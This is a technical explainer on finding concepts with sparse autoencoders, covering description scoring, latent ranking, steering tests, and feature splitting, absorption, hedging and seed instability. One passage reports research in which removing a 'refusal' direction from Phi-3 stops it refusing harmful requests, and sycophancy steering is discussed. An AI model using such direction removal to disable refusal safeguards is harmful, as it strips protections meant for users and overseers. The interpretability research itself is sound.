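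A description may be wrong. The usual check is to give a language model the description and some new texts, and ask it to predict which texts activate the latent. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of this check in SAEBench, a public test suite for SAEs. The score is the fraction of predictions that are correct, so 17 correct predictions out of 20 give a score of 0.85.

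A latent's description can score well even if the latent misses much of the concept someone is looking for. If a latent is active only on news reports about earthquakes, the description "news reports about earthquakes" could score almost perfectly, although the latent misses most other mentions of earthquakes. The descriptions also come from the strongest activations. Sixteen passages out of 1.7 million sentences are little evidence of what activates the latent weakly, and weak activations may be far more common.

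### Ranking latents with labelled examples

Researchers looking for a particular concept can start with one group of texts that contain it and another group that don't. They encode every token's activation vector and reduce each latent's values to one number per text, usually the maximum or average over the text's tokens. Then they compare each latent's average in the two groups.

Ranking latents by the raw difference between their mean activations with and without the concept favours those that take large values. Suppose latent A averages 5 with the concept and 3 without it, with a standard deviation of 4 within each group. Latent B averages 0.6 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A ranks first by raw difference, with 2 compared to 0.5 for B. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.5 for A and 2 for B, and B is clearly the better sign of the concept. Statisticians call this standardised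 difference Cohen's d.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ranked latents by Cohen's d to find candidate reasoning features. For each combination of model, layer and dataset in their main experiments, the average d of the top 100 latents was between about 0.7 and 1.0, which is conventionally a medium to large effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) instead uses the difference in how often a latent is active in the two groups, then drops latents that barely change the model's output when amplified.

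This method is quick and needs no descriptions, but it finds latents that respond to any difference between the two sets of texts. If the sarcastic texts come from social media and the sincere ones from newspapers, latents for slang will rank highly too. Carefully matching the texts reduces the problem, but nobody can match them on everything.

### Connecting a concept vector to the dictionary

The same labelled examples also give a concept vector without an SAE, either as a difference of means or as the weights of a linear probe. Researchers may still want to know which latents such a vector corresponds to. For the difference of means v, there is an exact answer. Each activation vector equals its reconstruction plus an error e, and the decoder is linear, so averaging over the two groups and subtracting gives

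v = Δf₁d₁ + Δf₂d₂ + … + Δf_M d_M + Δe

Here Δfᵢ is latent i's average value with the concept minus its average without it, and Δe is the same difference for the reconstruction error. The decoder's offset cancels. If all the feature directions have length 1, ranking latents by the difference in their averages over tokens picks out the longest terms in this sum. But the sum may have thousands of small terms, in which case no single latent stands for the concept.

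A simpler comparison computes the cosine similarity between the concept vector and each feature direction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions are similar to a probe's direction tend to be comparably effective at changing a model's behaviour, and suggests using this similarity to supplement rankings based on activation. Cosines can mislead when feature directions overlap, since a latent may have a high cosine with the concept vector only because its direction is close to that of another latent, which is the one that represents the concept.

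Feeding v into the SAE's encoder to see which latents become active gives misleading results, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* The encoder's biases cancel when we subtract the scores of two activation vectors, but if we subtract the vectors first and then encode the result, the encoder adds its full bias to a vector that should have none.

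Mayne and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B with a difference of means for *corrigibility*, a model's willingness to accept correction. They computed the vector from 340 pairs of prompts. It was much shorter than a normal activation vector, so the biases largely determined the latents' values. The two most active latents had values of 95.0 and 36.3, while a vector of zeros gave 89.1 and 35.9 for the same two latents.

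Scaling the vector v up to a normal length did not solve the problem. Some components of activation vectors are present regardless of the text, and the SAE learns biases that offset them. Subtraction removes these components from v, and making v longer does not restore them.

The encoder also discards negative components. A latent that is more active without the concept should have a negative weight in v, but an SAE's latents cannot be negative. Of the latents active on either type of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility.

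A negative component can even make the wrong latents active. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, suppose the two groups differ only in that texts without the concept contain d₂ at strength 1. The difference of means is then −d₂, whose scores are (0.5, −1, 0.5), and the encoder returns (0.5, 0, 0.5). Latents 1 and 3 are active even though only latent 2 differs between the groups. Mayne and colleagues found a real case in two latents with a cosine of −0.82. One was strongly active on the prompts without corrigibility, but the encoder activated the other, which was rarely active on either type of prompt.

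One proposal is to encode the activation vectors first and then subtract the codes, which gives the Δf values above with their signs intact. The SAE then encodes only the kind of vector it was trained on. However, both codes contain reconstruction errors, which may add up.

### Rebuilding, filtering and relearning the vector

Another option is to keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a method such as gradient pursuit, which looks for a few feature directions whose weighted sum approximates the concept vector. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applies this to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The researchers started with a direction whose removal from the residual stream at every layer stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Gradient pursuit rebuilt this direction from two latents. Judging by the texts that activate them most,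 both relate to refusal, and one seems to respond more to apologies.

Removing the rebuilt direction suppressed refusals at least as well as removing the original, without lowering scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The same two latents also ranked highest in the difference between the average codes of harmful and harmless prompts, which supports the approach Mayne and colleagues recommend, at least in this case.

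The refusal result may be fragile. The researchers tested it on only 100 prompts with one safety classifier, and the outcome depended on how many latents they used. They also extracted the original direction from the weights of a modified copy of Phi-3, so it may not have been the best refusal direction to rebuild. Results were weaker for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Phi-3, three latents had less effect than the original vector, and in two Gemma models no sparse combination reproduced the effect.

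In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the SAE to clean the examples rather than to explain the vector. They encode each activation vector, keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two groups, and set the rest to zero. They then decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. Finally, they compute a difference of means or train a probe on the cleaned vectors. For the difference of means, this deletes the terms with the smallest |Δf| from the sum above. Anything the SAE failed to capture stays in, including any noise.

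Zhao and colleagues tested the vectors on six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. They added the vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many more of the model's answers to 50 prompts showed the behaviour. They found that filtering improved the difference of means for five behaviours and the probe for four, but they chose the best of four values of k for each behaviour, which favours the filtered vectors.

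Averaged over the six behaviours, their figures are less favourable to filtering. The unfiltered difference of means raised the share of answers with the behaviour by 19.7 percentage points, and the filtered versions raised it by 19.0 to 23.3 points, depending on k. The unfiltered probe raised it by 17.3 points and the filtered ones by 12.3 to 16.3, so filtering made probes worse at every setting. With 50 prompts, one answer changes the share by two percentage points. The results suggest that filtering helps the difference of means slightly at most, and does not help probes.

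A concept's direction can also be learned from the codes. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) studied whether attributes such as a speaker's first language affected the grades that two neural networks gave to spoken English. They trained linear classifiers on SAE codes and passed the classifiers' weights through the decoder to get directions in the original space. A network may encode an attribute without using it, so they also measured the cosine between the attribute's direction and the direction that most increases the predicted grade.

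The classifiers separated the groups more easily in the codes than in the original vectors. Some of this gain may come from the extra dimensions, since one SAE had 6,144 latents and the training data covered only 1,657 speakers. The directions became less informative about influence. In a layer with 20 entries, the cosine for Dutch as a first language was 0.48 with the ordinary method and 0.08 with the SAE, but in a layer with 2,048 entries, it was 0.04 with both.

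An auditor who relied on the SAE would therefore have missed most of the network's sensitivity to Dutch speakers. This sensitivity may or may not be unfair, since human examiners also gave these speakers higher marks. Labroo and colleagues point out that training an SAE to reconstruct activation vectors does not reward preserving this sensitivity. The mapping may also contribute, because a classifier's weights specify how to read a code, whereas the decoder specifies what each latent adds to an activation vector.

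### Testing candidates on counterexamples

A latent found by either route may respond only to words that tend to accompany the concept. Ma and colleagues tested whether this was true of latents that appear to represent reasoning. They compared ordinary web text with text from two collections of questions with written-out reasoning, one of them made up of hard mathematics problems. Such reasoning is full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a latent that only detects "wait" would separate the two groups well.

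Ma and colleagues give a theoretical argument that sparsity favours latents that respond to fixed cues. Suppose that activation vectors from reasoning texts contain a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", at strength 1. The rest of the reasoning has the same total size, but its wording and steps vary, so it is spread over 100 orthogonal directions, with a typical strength of about 0.1 along each. Even with a perfect dictionary, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 would lower the cue only to 0.8 but set most of the other strengths to zero. By their formula, the code keeps at most about 5% of the squared length of everything except the cue. They prove a similar result for TopK.

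This argument shows how an SAE could pick up the cue and miss the reasoning, but it doesn't show that SAEs actually do so. The experiments are more important than the theory because the theory assumes that reasoning texts have only the cue in common, and the search was meant to find out whether reasoning has a direction of its own.

In the first experiment, Ma and colleagues took the top 100 latents from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and identified the tokens and short phrases that activated each latent most. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text, for example by adding three tokens at the beginning or replacing random words. A latent for reasoning should hardly respond to this, but 45–90% of the candidates responded. That range includes effects as small as a Cohen's d of 0.2. The share with large effects, of at least 0.8, was 23–66% in the main experiments.

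They then examined 248 of the latents that had passed. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, guessed what pattern each latent detected and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and it counted if the latent reached more than half of its highest value on the reasoning texts. The second kind was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but removed the pattern, and it counted if the latent stayed below 5% of that value. After up to ten rounds per latent, Gemini judged whether the latent represented reasoning.

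None of the 248 latents passed. Many responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

This is strong evidence against calling any of these latents a reasoning feature, but the test was very demanding. A latent could correlate fairly well with reasoning and still fail on a few texts that a capable model had written to defeat it. The same model proposed the patterns, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict. The zero would be easier to interpret if we knew how many latents for something concrete, such as a famous bridge, would pass the same test. Ma and colleagues limit the conclusion to single latents, since reasoning could be spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly.

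The method works for other concepts too. To check a sarcasm latent, for example, a researcher would test it on sincere uses of "oh, great" and on sarcastic remarks without stock phrases.

### Steering as a test

Counterexamples test what makes a latent active, but they don't show whether the language model uses the latent's feature direction. Researchers test that by *steering*, which means adding the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and seeing what changes. The new vector is x + αmd, where x is the original residual stream vector, d is the feature direction, m is usually the latent's highest value on some set of texts, and α controls the strength.

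The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Anthropic let the public try it for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic also reported latents related to deception, racism and the making of bombs and biological weapons. Lee thought these could lead to tools for detecting or even preventing misbehaviour. Golden Gate Claude showed that a feature direction can control a large model's output in the way its description suggests. We can't tell from one success how often this happens, and in later tests many latents with clear descriptions steered badly.

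Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. They estimate which tokens a latent's feature direction promotes by applying the model's final step to it, which converts a vector to scores for possible next tokens. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the latent's list. The latent's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

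The *output score* measures whether steering actually promotes the listed tokens. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer strongly with the latent. They find the listed token that now ranks highest among possible next tokens, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and calculate

p × (1 − r/V)

The output score is this value minus the value without steering. It is close to 1 if steering makes a listed token almost certain.

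A latent's input and output scores can differ widely. In one Gemma 2 model, a latent in layer 8 is most active on the word "primary", and its list consists of variants of that word, so its input score is 0.82. Its output score is almost zero, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of variants of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

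Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that latents rarely scored high on both. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores in the last third. The passages that activate a latent may mainly show what it detects, which would explain why descriptions based on them are a poor guide to steering.

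Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering on AxBench. In this benchmark, a language model rates steered answers from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a trained intervention | 0.78 | 0.76 |
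| Difference of means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE latents, in AxBench's original tests | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE latents, new tests, no filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE latents, new tests, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering makes steering two to three times better. Their filtered scores are about three times as high as AxBench's original scores for SAEs, but only 1.9 times as high as their own unfiltered scores at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31, so much of the threefold gain must come from other differences between the two sets of tests. The filter also rejects latents without improving any. In the random sample, requiring an output score of at least 0.01 ruled out about 60% of them, and anyone whose concept matches a rejected latent still needs another method. Asking for the concept in the prompt remains about twice as good as the best SAE result.

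Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three open models, using five sparsity rules and six levels of L0. For each SAE, they compared the average score of its descriptions with its average steering score on AxBench. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties, when 50% would be expected by chance. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with an L0 of about 50 and seemed to vanish above 500, although the estimates for individual levels are imprecise.

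They also proposed choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B to 0.33, from 0.13 without selection and 0.23 with selection by output score. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but their scores imply only about 30%. The 52.52% is the difference between two percentage gains over steering without selection.

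After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This shows that description scores are little help in choosing an SAE for steering. Because the comparison was between whole SAEs, it doesn't show that an individual latent steers worse when its description is better.

*Look Before You Steer* searched for the strength at which each latent produces a response and found that steering becomes harder in later layers. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the latents at layer 20 failed to respond at the highest strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. This does not necessarily contradict the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found in late layers, because an output score shows whether a latent promotes its own tokens at one fixed strength, not how much strength it needs to produce a response.

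Steering results are also easy to misread as evidence about what a latent represents. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a latent that detects "wait" may make a model write "wait" more often and so change its style, even if the latent has nothing to do with reasoning. When they steered Gemma 3 12B with three of their top candidates, accuracy never improved. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, steering with one latent reduced accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

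Feature directions may not have a special effect on the model. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, researchers rotated activation vectors in an early layer towards various directions, without changing their length, and measured how far the vectors in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations towards a difference of means, such as the one between English and Mandarin prompts, had a large effect. Rotations towards feature directions had to be much larger to have such an effect, and mostly behaved like rotations towards random directions, which were differences between the activation vectors of unrelated texts. This was true even when the researchers rotated activation vectors from English prompts towards the feature directions of latents that were strongly active on Mandarin.

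These experiments used layers 2 and 7. Arad and colleagues found output scores close to zero in early layers, so the result may not hold for latents in later layers that pass their filter. Part of the gap may also arise because the difference between English and Mandarin prompts is a sum over many latents, and a single feature direction is only one term in that sum.

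## Why one concept rarely gets exactly one feature

SAE training does not require a dictionary to have exactly one latent per concept, which complicates the search for a concept's latent. A dictionary that splits a concept among several latents, or combines two concepts in one, can achieve a lower loss than one with a single latent per concept. How the dictionary assigns concepts to latents also depends on the number of latents and on the random initial weights.

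### Splitting

A wider SAE often has several specific latents where a narrower one, trained on the same activation vectors, has a single general latent. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give an example from Anthropic's 2023 SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. One latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A wider SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

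Sparsity explains why one concept rarely gets exactly one feature. Let p be the direction for punctuation, and suppose a comma adds a direction c and a question mark adds a direction q. If an SAE has a latent for each of p, c and q, every comma needs two active latents. An SAE with latents for p + c and p + q needs only one, and it reconstructs the comma just as well. Once such latents cover every punctuation mark, a general punctuation latent no longer improves the reconstruction. As Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the general direction then remains only as a component of the specific ones. If p, c and q are orthogonal and equally long, p + c and p + q each have a cosine of 0.71 with p and 0.5 with each other. Someone looking for the punctuation direction would find a group of similar directions, none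 equal to p.

A split concept can still be easy to find. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that detect the first letter of a token. In one SAE, they found a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and checked whether each added latent markedly improved the probe. Sparser SAEs split letters more often. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, since both latents are easy to identify and some uses may call for two.

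### Absorption

Gaps in a general latent are harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that was active on most tokens starting with "S" but silent on "short". The SAE had another latent for "short" in its various forms, and that latent also supplied the information about the first letter. They called this *feature absorption*, where a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent appears to cover.

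Counting active latents shows why sparsity favours it. Let p now be the unit direction for "starts with S" and c an orthogonal unit direction for whatever else distinguishes "short". Since "short" always starts with "S", c never occurs without p. The table compares the codes from two possible dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Code for another S-word, p | Code for "short", p + c |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per concept: p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
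| Absorption: p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly. In the artificial data that Chanin and colleagues used, the general concept was present in 25% of the vectors and the specific one in 5%. With one latent per concept, the average number of active latents is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Absorption lowers it to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An L1 penalty also favours absorption, because the average sum of the latents' values falls from 0.30 to 0.27. With TopK, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which can then reduce the reconstruction error.

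A one-step encoder can produce the absorbing code without any error. The general latent needs the encoder direction p − c, which gives a score of 1 for p and 0 for p + c. The specific latent needs √2·c, which gives 0 for p and 1.41 for p + c. The general latent's feature direction is still exactly p, so inspecting it does not reveal the gap. The specific latent's feature direction contains as much of p as of c.

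Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on such data, and it learned this absorbing solution. When the same concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss if one concept always implies the other.

In the real SAE, the feature direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But on "short" this latent's value was about five times the general latent's usual value, so it added about as much of the probe's direction to the residual stream as the general latent usually does. Zeroing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent's feature direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the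 model had been getting the letter "S" from the "short" latent.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The paper's measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only if all the latents for a letter are inactive and a single other latent clearly has the largest effect on the spelling.

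First letters are a convenient test because it is clear which words start with "S", but most users of SAEs care about other concepts. Bussmann and colleagues found a more meaningful case in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. Gaps like these also make a latent worse at detecting its concept, which is a particular concern for concepts such as bias and deception.

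### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider, but narrow SAEs have the opposite problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents to give two correlated concepts one each, a latent for one concept also represents part of the other. They call this *hedging*, and it is caused by reconstruction error rather than sparsity.

An SAE with a single latent shows the effect. Suppose that 30% of activation vectors equal p, 10% equal p + c, and the rest are zero. Suppose also that the latent has no biases and that its encoder and feature directions are the same unit vector. If that vector is p, the squared error is 0 on the vectors equal to p and 1 on those equal to p + c, for an average of 0.10. The best direction is about 0.96p + 0.29c. It raises the error on p to 0.08 but lowers the error on p + c to 0.45, and the average falls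 to 0.07. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so adding a small error on common vectors can lower the average if it reduces a large error on rarer ones. A stronger sparsity penalty would not help, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same vectors as the pure one.

A latent can also mix two correlated concepts that don't form a hierarchy. In other artificial data, Chanin and colleagues found that when two concepts were negatively correlated, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other. When the concepts were positively correlated, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When they were independent, the latent learned its own concept correctly, and the decoder's offset took on the average of the other.

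| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the loss | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Concepts at risk | One that always implies another | Any correlated concepts |
| Latents | Enough for both concepts | Too few for both |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually more absorption | Less hedging |
| What changes in the general latent | Only its encoder direction | Its encoder and feature directions |

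To test whether latents in language model SAEs hedge, mixing in concepts that have no latent of their own, researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training, with an unextended copy trained for the same time as a control. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent for the missing concept should remove that concept from the old latent's feature direction. The old directions did change more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the widest tested. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

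The comparison with random directions may exaggerate the amount of hedging. Trained feature directions tend to lie where activation vectors vary most, and further training probably moves old latents within the same region, whether or not they were hedging. But the steep fall in hedging as SAEs get wider fits the theory. Chanin and colleagues think that even very wide SAEs almost certainly lack latents for some of a model's concepts. If so, most feature directions contain at least a little of other concepts.

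### What changes with width

Splitting, absorption and hedging all depend on width, so SAEs of different sizes should learn different sets of latents from the same model. Leask and colleagues compared such sets by *stitching*, or moving latents from one SAE to another, which is possible because each latent adds its own term to the reconstruction. They added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent supplied something the narrower SAE lacked, and they called it *novel*. If the reconstruction got worse, the SAE was now representing the same thing twice.

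Researchers trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one usually improved the narrower SAE if the latent's cosine similarity with every feature direction already there was below 0.7. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the one with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its nearest counterparts was only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the narrower SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The best threshold for Gemma 2 2B was 0.4, so there is no universal cosine similarity at which two latents count as the same.

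A narrower SAE is therefore incomplete, but widening it can change the latents as well as add more. Some latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in the narrower one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. To represent a blue square, a dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Sparsity favours the nine combinations even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

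A *meta-SAE* can test whether real latents are combinations of other features. It is an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE instead of on activation vectors. One meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents reconstructed the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using about four meta-latents for each. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein was a sum that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". Absorption would produce a component like the last one. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

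The meta-SAE result shows that a direction with a single clear description can contain several more general directions, so adding the Einstein direction to the residual stream would add those as well. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the latents are not just sums of these parts. The result also doesn't show that the model itself builds its concept of Einstein from them.

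### What changes with the random seed

A number called the *seed* determines the random weights from which training starts. The loss has many local minima, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine between partners, once for encoder directions and once for feature directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

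In Pythia 160M, a small open model, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their latents. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents. Other studies have found much more agreement.

| Study | Model | Latents per SAE | Sparsity rule | Latents that recur |
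|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Pairs of equal size | ReLU with L1 penalty | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | ReLU with L1 penalty | 81% in at least 95% of other runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | TopK, k = 64 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | TopK | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | TopK | 30% |

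The middle rows come from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds for their main experiment. Their criterion is stricter than comparing two SAEs. With TopK, the average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the sparsity rule and dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and that agreement fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than 50% of features recur, but no single percentage applies to all SAEs.

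More training makes latents recur more consistently across runs, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent unstable if it recurred in at most 5% of the other runs. As they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without learning the same latents as another run. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its latents closely matched those of the larger run. That share rose to 29% with 50 million tokens.

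Unstable latents, those that fail to recur, are mostly less important. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. However, some latents without a counterpart in the other SAE are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good guide to when it was active.

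Unstable latents can still reflect real structure in the activations. Suppose that activation vectors spread evenly in every direction within a plane, and that an SAE covers the plane with three feature directions 120° apart. Rotating all three by 60° gives an equally good dictionary, although each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old ones. Two SAEs can therefore cover the same plane without sharing any latents. Concepts that form curves could cause instability in this way.

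Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for something similar in GPT-2. The space that best covered the unstable directions of one SAE also covered those of another fairly well. They reproduced the effect with artificial concepts, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the concepts outside the plane almost perfectly, but latents for those inside it recurred only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable directions effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing the shared space narrows down a latent's direction far less than knowing the plane does in the artificial example. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

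### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent splitting and absorption. Bussmann and colleagues train one dictionary in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation vector by itself:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first group of latents, x̂₂ uses a larger group that includes the first, and x̂ₙ uses them all. For Gemma 2 2B, the groups contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. BatchTopK kept the codes sparse, and a small extra loss term discouraged dead latents.

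This discourages absorption. In the example with "short", suppose the first group contains the general latent for "S" but not the latent for "short". If the general latent is active on "short", the first group reconstructs p and misses c, so its squared error is 1. If the general latent is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents, but it now increases the first group's error. Specific latents can still appear in the later groups.

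The results at an L0 of 40 fit this explanation. The absorption rate is the share of the probe's correct detections that meet Chanin and colleagues' criteria for absorption. It was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, but it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

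Those costs are modest, but the first group of a Matryoshka SAE is itself a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. In the same example, the first group can reduce its error by mixing some of c into the general latent. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two faults by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step from a larger group to the next smaller one gave better results on several tests than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. On one test of removing unwanted concepts, results were better with higher weights for the small groups, for reasons they don't fully understand. They also show that a single weight cannot always remove both faults for every concept.

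*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same latents in another run. An L1 penalty gives more stable latents but worse reconstructions. At an L0 of about 60, Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explained 83% of the variance with the L1 penalty and 89% with TopK.

One method achieved both stability and accuracy by pooling the feature directions of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from the directions most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs to get one. The further training made some latents less likely to recur, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

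Recurrence across training runs is useful evidence that a latent reflects something in the language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred, although many still had descriptions that scored well. But recurrence does not show that a latent covers its whole concept. Sparsity favours absorption in every run, so a latent for "S" could recur with the same gaps.

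### Several dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, and they are unsure whether a unique set of basic features exists. The example of colours and shapes supports this view, since both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape exactly. Someone studying colour would prefer the six latents, while someone looking for blue squares would prefer the nine.

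This argument supports the dictionary as a whole, but not every label attached to its latents. If a latent is labelled "starts with S" but does not activate on "short", the label is wrong, however well the SAE reconstructs the word. The description of a hedged latent also omits part of what the latent adds to the residual stream. Finally, the argument does not establish whether the model uses one of the possible decompositions in its own computation, since several dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well.

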